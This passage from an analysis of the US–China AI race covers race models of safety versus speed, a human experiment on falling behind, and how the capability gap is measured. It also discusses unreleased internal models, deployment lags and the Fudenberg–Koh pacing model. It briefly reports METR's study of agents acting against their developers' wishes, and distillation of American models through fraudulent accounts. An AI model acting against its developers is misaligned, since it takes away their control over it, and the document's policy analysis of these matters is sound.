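If both have correct beliefs, each expects to win half the time. So *s* = 1 / (4 × 0.5) = 0.50, and each state's performance is its capability minus 0.50.

Now suppose each credits the other with 0.5 too much performance. Each thinks its rival's performance is equal to its own full capability, *x*, so whatever safety it chooses will put it behind by that amount. Its believed chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(4*s*)). Putting this into the formula gives

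*s* = (1 + exp(−4*s*)) / 4

The solution is about 0.32. If each instead credits the other with 0.5 too little, it thinks it will be ahead by 1 − *s*, and the equation becomes

*s* = (1 + exp(4 × (1 − *s*))) / 4

which gives about 0.80. Since both states choose the same level of safety, the risk of disaster is 1 − *s* whoever wins.

| What each side believes about the other's performance | Believed chance of winning | Safety | Risk of disaster |
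|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 too high | 22% | 0.32 | 68% |
| 0.5 too low | 69% | 0.80 | 20% |

This illustration uses the payoffs of Emery-Xu and colleagues but isn't one of their results, and it holds each side's belief about its rival's performance fixed. The error is large, equal to all the performance that a state with correct beliefs could gain by giving up its precautions altogether. It can't be converted into months of lead, so the percentages don't measure how dangerous the real AI race is. They show only that a mistake about a rival can change the risk a great deal even when the true positions haven't changed.

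In the middle row, both states wrongly think they are behind, so neither is careful. The risk of disaster is therefore far higher than when a real gap produces the same belief in one state. If one state really were ahead by 1 in capability and took full precautions, its performance would equal the other's full capability. The state behind would then hold the same belief as in the middle row and choose the same safety level of 0.32. But the risk of disaster would be only 15 per cent, as in the earlier table, because the leader would be careful and would usually win.

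If only one state overestimates its rival, the risk of disaster still rises by most of the amount it would if both did. Suppose the mistaken state chooses a safety level of 0.32, while the other judges capabilities correctly, expects an ordinary race and chooses 0.50. The mistaken state then performs better and wins about 67 per cent of the time, and the risk of disaster is about 62 per cent. If the other state noticed and responded, it would cut its safety level to about 0.42, and the risk would rise to about 64 per cent.

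By contrast, if only one state is complacent, underestimating its rival and choosing 0.80, it wins just 23 per cent of the time. The risk falls only from 50 to about 43 per cent, because the less careful rival usually wins. Most of the benefit in the bottom row of the table comes from both states being complacent, which no government could count on. A government that cared strongly about winning would also be unwise to choose complacency, since it would believe its chances were 69 per cent when they were really 23.

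In a real race, each side would sometimes see what the other had done and correct its beliefs, but only after a delay. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer deployment lag makes abandoning pacing more tempting. In a paper on monitoring, Fudenberg and Koh find that quicker detection can both help and hinder a mutual stop.

A race can also be dangerous when no one in it is mistaken. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Correcting their beliefs about each other would not remove their incentive to race.

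### An experiment on being behind

The models assume that racers calculate their best choice, and people may not. Fernández Domingos and Han, whose experiment found some tendency to take risks when behind, ran it between June 2024 and July 2025 and analysed choices by 338 people recruited online. Each played the part of a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose at the same moment between two moves:

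- A safe move took a player forward 1 step. It paid 1 unit if the opponent also played safe, and 0.6 if not.
- An unsafe move took a player forward 1.5 steps. It paid 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one.

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, if the winner had played unsafe in every round.

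The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but players in both groups chose the unsafe move about 56 per cent of the time. Players did respond somewhat to the size of the risk, since those in a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose the unsafe move 64 per cent of the time. The researchers also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not.

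For the exploratory finding about falling behind, the researchers estimated how the odds of an unsafe move changed with the player's lead in steps, allowing the effect to depend on both players' previous moves. When both had just played safe, the coefficient on the lead was −0.296 (p = 0.048), so each extra step behind was associated with about 34 per cent higher odds of an unsafe move. A player who would otherwise choose the unsafe move half the time would choose it about 57 per cent of the time when one step further behind.

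That is weak evidence for a claim as broad as the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*. The estimate comes from an analysis that accounts for each player's first move. Without that adjustment, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern reverses, and being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play. A simpler analysis that assumes the lead has the same effect in every situation gives a small positive coefficient of 0.106 (p < 0.1). The results are hard to interpret partly because players get ahead by playing unsafe, so the leaders include many who were inclined to play that way from the start.

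The opponent's last move was a better predictor. The odds of an unsafe reply were about 80 per cent higher after an unsafe move than after a safe one (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). But the coefficient shrinks to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others. They caution against treating any of these associations as causal.

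Part of the effect may also come from the rules of the game rather than from fear of falling behind. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could play unsafe for the higher payment at no risk. The loser of a real AI race would have no such protection from a disaster that it or the winner caused.

Since the players always saw the true positions, the experiment provides no direct evidence about people who wrongly believe they are behind. Studying them would require showing players a blurred or false position and comparing those who were level but thought they were behind with those who knew they were level.

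AI players are a poor substitute for human players for now. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with seven language models and found that the models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind. Some models reproduced the rules well but made errors about the state of the race or their expected payoffs, and presenting the same game differently could change their moves.

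## How the distance between American and Chinese AI is measured

The race models represent each state's capability as a number. People have to estimate the capability of real AI from test scores, and their 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models anywhere from level with the American frontier to about eight months behind it.

Estimates can differ this much even for a single model. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see) and ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text answers. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, it outscored Opus 4.8 on 30 but Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, as scaling01 (2026) counted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the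 US Frontier?*

The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government testing bodies, were less impressed with Kimi K3. For their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they had the model attack a simulated company network. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. All these results can be correct because they measure different things.

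### Percentage gaps

The simplest method compares the best American and best Chinese scores on the same test or ranking. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, tracks the gap this way. The gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It was around 3 per cent after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

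Neither account explains what the percentage is a percentage of, although ChinaTechNews mentions LiveBench, a public ranking of models. This matters because the same results can make the gap look small or large. Suppose an American model solves 98 of 100 problems and a Chinese model solves 92. The Chinese score is about 6 per cent lower, but the Chinese model fails four times as often.

Expressing a gap as a percentage makes even less sense for ratings. Arena, which produced the rankings Axios reported, asks users which of two models gave the better answer and turns their votes into ratings like those used in chess. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If an American model is rated 1,500 and a Chinese model 1,455, the Chinese rating is 3 per cent lower, and users should prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would widen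 the percentage gap to 9 per cent without changing users' preferences.

The Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index among the reports in which China appears to be erasing the American lead this year. It also quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

### Months behind

The second method converts a score into time:

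1. Put the models on one scale, usually by combining many benchmarks.
2. Take the Chinese model's score.
3. Find the first American model that scored at least as high.
4. Count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in the data are from December 2025.

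Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, shows how the calculation works. It scored 145.05 on the index. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, had scored 146.76, so Kimi was a little under seven months behind. But Epoch's margin of error for Kimi runs from 142.80 to 146.99. If Kimi's true score is at the low end, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March had already matched it, and the lag is more than seven months. If it is at the high end, Kimi was better than o3, and the first American model to match it was probably xAI's Grok 4, released four months before Kimi in July.

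This method measures how old an American model was when a Chinese model matched it, which may differ from how long China will need to match today's best American model. If an American company released a far better model tomorrow, Kimi's lag behind o3 would be the same.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, and in May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. This comparison leaves out any closed Chinese models, so it does not measure the gap between Chinese and American AI. People easily confuse the two because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

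### Government tests

A government tester can choose its own tests and run every model under similar conditions. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). Two of the benchmarks used non-public problems.

CAISI combined the results, along with those of other models and benchmarks, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that

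chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. On CAISI's version of the ability scale, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. DeepSeek V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

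CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a smaller gap. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released the previous December. On cyber tasks, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found the same match on cyber with different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its agreement with CAISI is good evidence that the gap in cyber skills narrowed, although UK AISI tested only two of the newer models. It thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight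 models.

### The estimates for 2026

The press has reported two more figures. The four-month figure in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* comes from a Mozilla report. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. Given the "may" in the headline, this is a possible future gap and shouldn't be averaged with the others.

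| Estimate | Date | Method and models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index, cited by Associated Press | 2026 | Annual survey of the field | Lead apparently disappearing |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, from ChinaTechNews | May and June 2026 | Percentage gap between leading models | 9%, then 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, from China Daily | After September 2026 release | The same series, after DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | About 3% |
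| Epoch AI | Models up to December 2025 | Months to match an American index score | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight against closed models, same index | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro matched with GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 matched with GPT-5.2; on cyber, with Opus 4.6 | About 6 months; 4 on cyber |
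| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 against the best American models on cyber tasks | Large, not given in months |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
| Ahmed | 27 November 2026 | Possible future gap | Up to 9 months |

Most measured gaps for 2026 models fall between four and eight months, but some informed people put the gap lower. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that it had narrowed to two or three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough.

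The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, rejects the assumption that Chinese models "remain safely six months behind" in cyber skills. It cites an American developer's finding from September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A five-month lag is close to the six months the Committee disputes, so the finding is weak evidence that the gap has closed. The Committee has a better case that such a gap isn't safe, since anyone can download the Chinese model and remove its safeguards.

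### Converting points into months

A gap in points and a gap in months are related by the speed of the American frontier:

gap in months = gap in points / points the frontier gained per month

The relevant speed is the average rate at which scores rise from the Chinese score to the best American score. The table gives three invented cases.

| | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points | Frontier's speed | Gap in months |
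|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test in its middle range | 70 | 50 | 20 | 3.3 a month | 6 |
| The same test two years later | 98 | 92 | 6 | 0.5 a month | 12 |
| A new test on which the frontier is speeding ahead | 60 | 36 | 24 | 8 a month | 3 |

Between the first and second rows, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 6 but doubles in months. Scores are already near the test's maximum, so a year of American progress added only 6 points. Faster progress at the frontier has the opposite effect, as in the third row, where the gap is the largest in points and the smallest in months.

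CAISI's figures provide a realistic example of the ceiling effect. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above DeepSeek V4, which means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek has an even chance on a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. If DeepSeek already succeeds 97 per cent of the time, the gap can be only about 3 percentage points, even though the difference in ability is the same.

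Which country appears to be ahead depends on the test. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent, slightly ahead of the American model Mythos Preview at 95.0. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1.

Scores on some tests rise so fast that a lag of a few months produces a large gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a rise from roughly 12 to 66.3 per cent on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. If that rise took a year, a six-month lag would appear as a gap of about 27 points. Something similar probably happened with cyber skills. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 arrived three months later and scored far lower, but it was not necessarily far behind in time.

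Comparing old point gaps with new ones is risky, even within one organization's figures, because the points on an index can change. In October 2025 Epoch AI put open-weight models about seven points behind and compared this gap with the one between o3 and GPT-5. In Epoch's later data, o3 and GPT-5 are only about three points apart, presumably because Epoch had re-estimated the index.

### Choosing tests and training for them

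Developers choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's tests put the same model eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop any after seeing the results.

The choice of tests affected the measured lag. DeepSeek scored within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on public tests of software engineering, science and mathematics, but more than 30 points behind on PortBench, an abstract reasoning test and a set of hacking challenges. Without those three tests, the lag would have looked much smaller. CAISI is part of the US government, which is a party to the race, and there is no neutral way to decide how much weight to give hacking relative to mathematics.

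Developers may also train on public test questions or similar problems, which can raise a model's score more than its general ability. People often suspect this when a Chinese model does well on public tests and badly on private ones. DeepSeek V4 fits this pattern, scoring 74 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, and 44 per cent on PortBench. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model with a similar overall ability score, scored 73 and 41 per cent, so the drop is poor evidence that DeepSeek in particular trained for the public test. PortBench may be harder for models at this level, or both developers may have trained for SWE-Bench Verified.

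The instructions given to a model also affect its scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, which is more than the difference between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models on those tests.

Two tests of related skills can put different models ahead. In Z.ai's results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits from known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0.

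### What distillation does to the gap

The House Homeland Security Committee reports that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models for distillation. The committee believes that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on abilities extracted this way.

A model that has learned to write exploits from another model's answers can still write them, so a test that records the skill is correct, and calling the skill "apparent" is partly misleading. But the score doesn't show how fast the developer could advance on its own. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) draw this distinction in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separating China's homegrown capabilities from those that depend on American models, smuggled chips and other outside help.

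Suppose the United States and China each gain one point a month on some index, and China is six points, or six months, behind. Suppose also that half of China's gain comes from distillation. If American companies block distillation completely, China gains only half a point a month, and after a year it is 12 points, or 12 months, behind. No one could have predicted this from the initial gap alone. The figure of one half is hypothetical, and the true share is hard to find out because developers who copy have good reason to hide it.

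Distillation may also make the gap uneven across tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. This is plausible because American companies restrict help with hacking, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. But Z.ai reported a much higher exploit score for GLM-5.3 a month later, so if the explanation is right, the shortage of answers did not hold back every Chinese developer for long.

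The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes how American companies and officials are now trying to cut off both distillation and computing power. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to both efforts. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much of China's earlier progress came from copying, because chips will have become scarcer at the same time.

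### How release dates move the figure

A country's lag is usually smallest on the day one of its companies releases a leading model, which is also when newspapers write about it. If a Chinese model is six months behind on release and no better Chinese model follows for six months, the country's best model will then match an American one that is a year old. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. With a 12-month wait, the lag in this example would reach 18 months before the next release. The national lag would grow less, because DeepSeek, Z.ai and others release models in between.

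The measured gap also depends on whether a model is dated from its announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, and Epoch's data includes both dates. Kimi K2 Thinking came a little under seven months after the release and more than ten months after the announcement, although the model OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced.

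All these methods depend on models that companies have released or chosen to let someone test. CAISI could test Mythos Preview when the public could not, so governments sometimes know a little more than everyone else. But even CAISI's lags of six and eight months run from one public release to another, so they measure the released lead and leave out any difference in deployment lag.

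## Unreleased models and the delay before rivals see them

Anthropic first gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card, a document describing its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic published the card on 7 April. In the six weeks between, the company's researchers worked with a model that improved on its predecessor more than most earlier releases had, while anyone estimating the American lead from public models was relying on an older one.

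### How long models stay inside

Outsiders learned about Mythos Preview in stages. By 26 March, 30 days after staff got access, a data leak had revealed the model's existence and Anthropic had confirmed that some customers were already trying it (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). On 7 April, 42 days after staff got access, Anthropic published test results and gave access to partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. It withheld the model from everyone else because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws.

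Anthropic made a model of this class generally available on 9 June, after 105 days, when it released Fable 5 (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Fable 5 is newer than Mythos Preview but not clearly much stronger. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Fable 5's underlying model scored 161.3 and Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Anthropic suspended access three days after the release to comply with American export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) quotes.

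The deployment lag for this model was 30, 42 or 105 days, depending on what counts as observing it. For a rival estimating Anthropic's position, 42 days is probably the most useful figure, because after that the rival could read detailed results, even though it couldn't run the model. Even that figure is a little uncertain, because staff received an unfinished version in February.

Some earlier lags were longer. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the longest phase of its training, about seven months before release, and kept its o1 model secret for ten months. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 but held back another model that had reached gold-medal standard on problems from a leading mathematics competition. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney expected that model to stay unreleased for months.

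The AI safety organization Redwood Research also argues that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing, so their staff learn about new abilities hardly any earlier than outsiders. Mythos Preview is a partial exception. Its 105-day delay was well short of ten months, but Anthropic held the model back because of the danger, and competition does less to shorten delays of that kind. A given delay also hides more new abilities from rivals when progress is faster.

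| Model | Known to exist internally | What outsiders then got | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Public release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Start date not given | End of secrecy | 10 months |
| Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | News of its existence | 30 days |
| | | Test results, access for partners | 42 days |
| | | General access to a newer model of the same class | 105 days |
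| Anthropic's "Model 2" | By 15 July 2026 | A description | At least 30 days |
| | | Access | None planned |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 14 August 2026 | Release to selected organizations | At least 20 days |

The typical lag may be shorter than these cases suggest, because companies and journalists are more likely to discuss a delay when it is long or the model is remarkable. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues) gives the usual range as "weeks or months", which fits the table but doesn't narrow the range much.

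### Models that may never come out

Model 2 appears in Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026. Staff were using it heavily for coding, generating data and work that the model does on its own over many steps. They noticed an improvement over Mythos 5 on many tasks, but it was smaller than the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. The company had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

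It is hard to say how far ahead Model 2 put Anthropic. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to a big jump on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, Mythos Preview 54.8 and Mythos 5 50.3. Since Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, the test is a poor way to measure a lead in months. Even a hidden lead of one or two months would matter, though, because most estimates put the gap between American and Chinese released models at only four to eight months.

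The risk report was a month out of date. According to a later Anthropic system card, it covered the company's models as of 15 July, so a rival could not learn from it what Anthropic had built since.

The broadest outside look at internal models came from METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies described how they were using them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. Where progress was easy to check, the agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement.

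This is good evidence that internal models are in serious use before outsiders can test them. But METR was studying the danger of agents acting against their developers' wishes, and it didn't report in its summary how many months ahead the internal models were. The report covered February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May, so even readers of the best independent account were at least seven weeks behind.

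### Results without the model

A developer can also reveal an unreleased model by publishing what it has done. According to SiliconANGLE, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model had solved several Erdős problems, mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and made advances in computational complexity theory. Such results put a lower bound on a model's abilities, but they don't show how often it fails or what else it can do, and the developer chooses which successes to announce.

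By mid-August, Axios was reporting that OpenAI had slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to attack even well-protected systems. On 3 September, OpenAI released the model to selected organizations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow "in the coming days" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). It kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment test that models like Astra must pass before staff may use them, but does not give the date Astra passed, so the 20-day delay is only a minimum.

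Even a general release can hide the abilities a rival most wants to measure. Fable 5 has the same trained parameters as Mythos 5 but comes with filters that detect certain requests. In Anthropic's apps, the filters pass those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card for the two models lists the blocked subjects, which include cybersecurity, biology, distillation and the development of frontier AI. A competitor therefore could not measure how much the model speeds up AI research by asking it to help build a frontier model, so the deployment lag for that ability continued after the release.

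### What is known about Chinese developers

None of these dates comes from a Chinese company, and METR tested models only at American ones. Gaps between public releases, such as those Epoch AI measures or the six months Moonshot usually leaves between major models, don't show when a company's staff start using an unreleased model.

There are indirect arguments for expecting either a quick release or a delay. A company that is behind has a commercial reason to release a good model quickly, before a better one makes it unremarkable. But a developer that publishes its models' parameters can't do what Anthropic did and reserve dangerous abilities for trusted partners, so it may have to hold back the whole model if it worries about misuse.

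The true American lead depends heavily on the missing figure, the Chinese lag. As with the hypothetical developers Alder and Birch, the true lead is the released lead plus the American lag minus the Chinese lag. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 gives a released lead of six months. If the American lag is between the 42 and 105 days of Mythos Preview (about 1.4 to 3.5 months), the true lead would be 7.4 to 9.5 months if Chinese companies release their models at once, and 1.4 to 3.5 months if they hold them for six months. They would have to be holding models back for at least seven months to be level.

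A lag that long is possible, since OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. But the American evidence can't show whether it is likely for Chinese labs, and assuming that their lag equals the American one is also a guess.

### Two firms that see each other late

A delay also affects whether two developers can trust each other to go slowly. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose top development speed is 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety work can handle, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. Firms that pace themselves move at speed *g* and stay on the threshold. If either firm's best deployed model goes above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

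Before a disaster, each firm's profits depend on both firms' deployed capabilities:

profit = exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability)

A larger *α* makes a firm's own progress more valuable, and a larger *β* makes its rival's progress more harmful. In the model, *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms gain if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

A firm releases each model a fixed lag, *L*, after building it internally. Until its release, the model earns nothing and the rival can't see it. If Alder secretly starts racing while Birch paces, Birch finds out only when Alder's first faster model comes out, *L* later. Birch then races too, but its own faster models take another *L* to come out. By that time Alder has a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L*, which Birch can't close because Alder is already at top speed.

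Alder's choice depends on what each path is worth. Fudenberg and Koh measure both values relative to the firm's profits at the start and leave out the first *L* units of time, because nothing Alder does now can change what it deploys then. If both firms pace for ever, profits grow at rate *g*(*α* − *β*) without any risk, and each firm gets

P(0) = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

If Alder races, it gets

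B(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(*r* − *α* + *βg*)*s* − Λ(*s*)) d*s* + exp(*β*(1 − *g*)*L*) × ∫ from *L* to ∞ of exp(−(*r* − *α* + *β*)*s* − Λ(*s*)) d*s*

Here *s* is the time since Alder's first faster model came out, and Λ(*s*) is the hazard, or rate of disaster, accumulated up to time *s*. The first integral covers the period when Birch's public models still advance at the slow pace. The second covers the open race that follows, and the factor in front of it is Alder's reward for its head start. A longer lag increases B(*L*), so it makes secret racing more attractive.

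### When pacing can hold

Joint pacing holds as a Nash equilibrium when neither firm would gain by departing from it alone. Whether it can hold depends on the **effective hazard**, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Proposition 4 of the paper gives three cases:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), pacing can't hold however short the lag is. The danger is too small to outweigh the profits from faster progress.
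- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and the actual hazard never reaches (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can hold only when *L* is no longer than *L*\*, the lag at which B(*L*\*) = P(0).
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can hold at any lag.

In the middle case, each firm paces as long as everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing, and races forever once it sees anything else. The threat to race is believable because slowing down at that point would lose a firm more in profits than it would gain from the reduced danger. In the most dangerous case, the firms don't need a threat, because each paces regardless of what the other does.

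Both firms racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag. So the proposition shows when two firms could keep to a slow pace, but not that they would. If each expects the other to race, both can race even when both would be better off pacing.

### A worked example

Suppose *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, and the hazard jumps from zero to a constant *λ* once a deployed model is above the threshold. The effective hazard is then *λ*. Pacing is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the two cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.

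With these numbers the integrals simplify to

B(*L*) = 1 / (1.5 + *λ*) − exp(−(1.5 + *λ*)*L*) × 0.5 / ((1.5 + *λ*)(2 + *λ*))

and setting this equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag at which pacing can hold:

*L*\* = −ln(0.8 × (2 + *λ*) × (1 − *λ*)) / (1.5 + *λ*)

At a hazard of 0.8, for example, the argument of the logarithm is 0.8 × 2.8 × 0.2 = 0.448, so *L*\* = 0.803 / 2.3, or about 0.35. The table compares what Alder gets from racing if Birch reacts immediately with what it gets if Birch never reacts.

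| Hazard | Value of racing if Birch reacts at once | Value of racing if Birch never reacts | Value of pacing | Longest lag for pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | 0.400 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.339 | 0.408 | 0.400 | 0.87 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.400 | Any |

Alder would race in the top row even if Birch could see everything, and it would not race in the bottom row even if Birch never found out. What Birch knows about Alder matters only in the cases between, where Alder benefits from racing if it can keep the secret long enough.

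Suppose the hazard is 0.8 and the lag is exactly 0.35. Alder speeds up at time 0, and its first faster model comes out at 0.35. Birch sees it and speeds up too, and its own faster models start to come out at 0.70. Alder's lead then stops growing, having reached 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 units of capability. From then on, until there is a disaster, Alder earns about 19 per cent more than it would in a level race. Together with the extra profits it earned earlier, this is just enough to offset the danger. With a slightly longer lag, Alder would race.

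### Why greater danger allows more secrecy

The longest tolerable lag rises from 0.09 to 0.87 as the hazard rises from 0.6 to 0.95, because the firm that breaks away faces the disaster along with everyone else. Secrecy gives the firm a lead that benefits it over time, and the greater the hazard, the less time it can expect to have. It then needs a larger head start to make racing worthwhile, and building one takes a longer lag.

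Both firms have to recognize the danger. If the true hazard is 0.95 but both believe it is 0.6, they will behave as if the longest safe lag were 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If firms cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

This does not make a more dangerous technology preferable, because if the firms race anyway, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time above the threshold is about 45 per cent at a hazard of 0.6 and 61 per cent at 0.95. Faster safety work is a better way to lengthen the tolerable lag. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the hazard stays at 0.6, the longest tolerable lag rises from 0.09 to about 0.28, because a racing firm gains less ground on one that paces.

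### Why the units are not months

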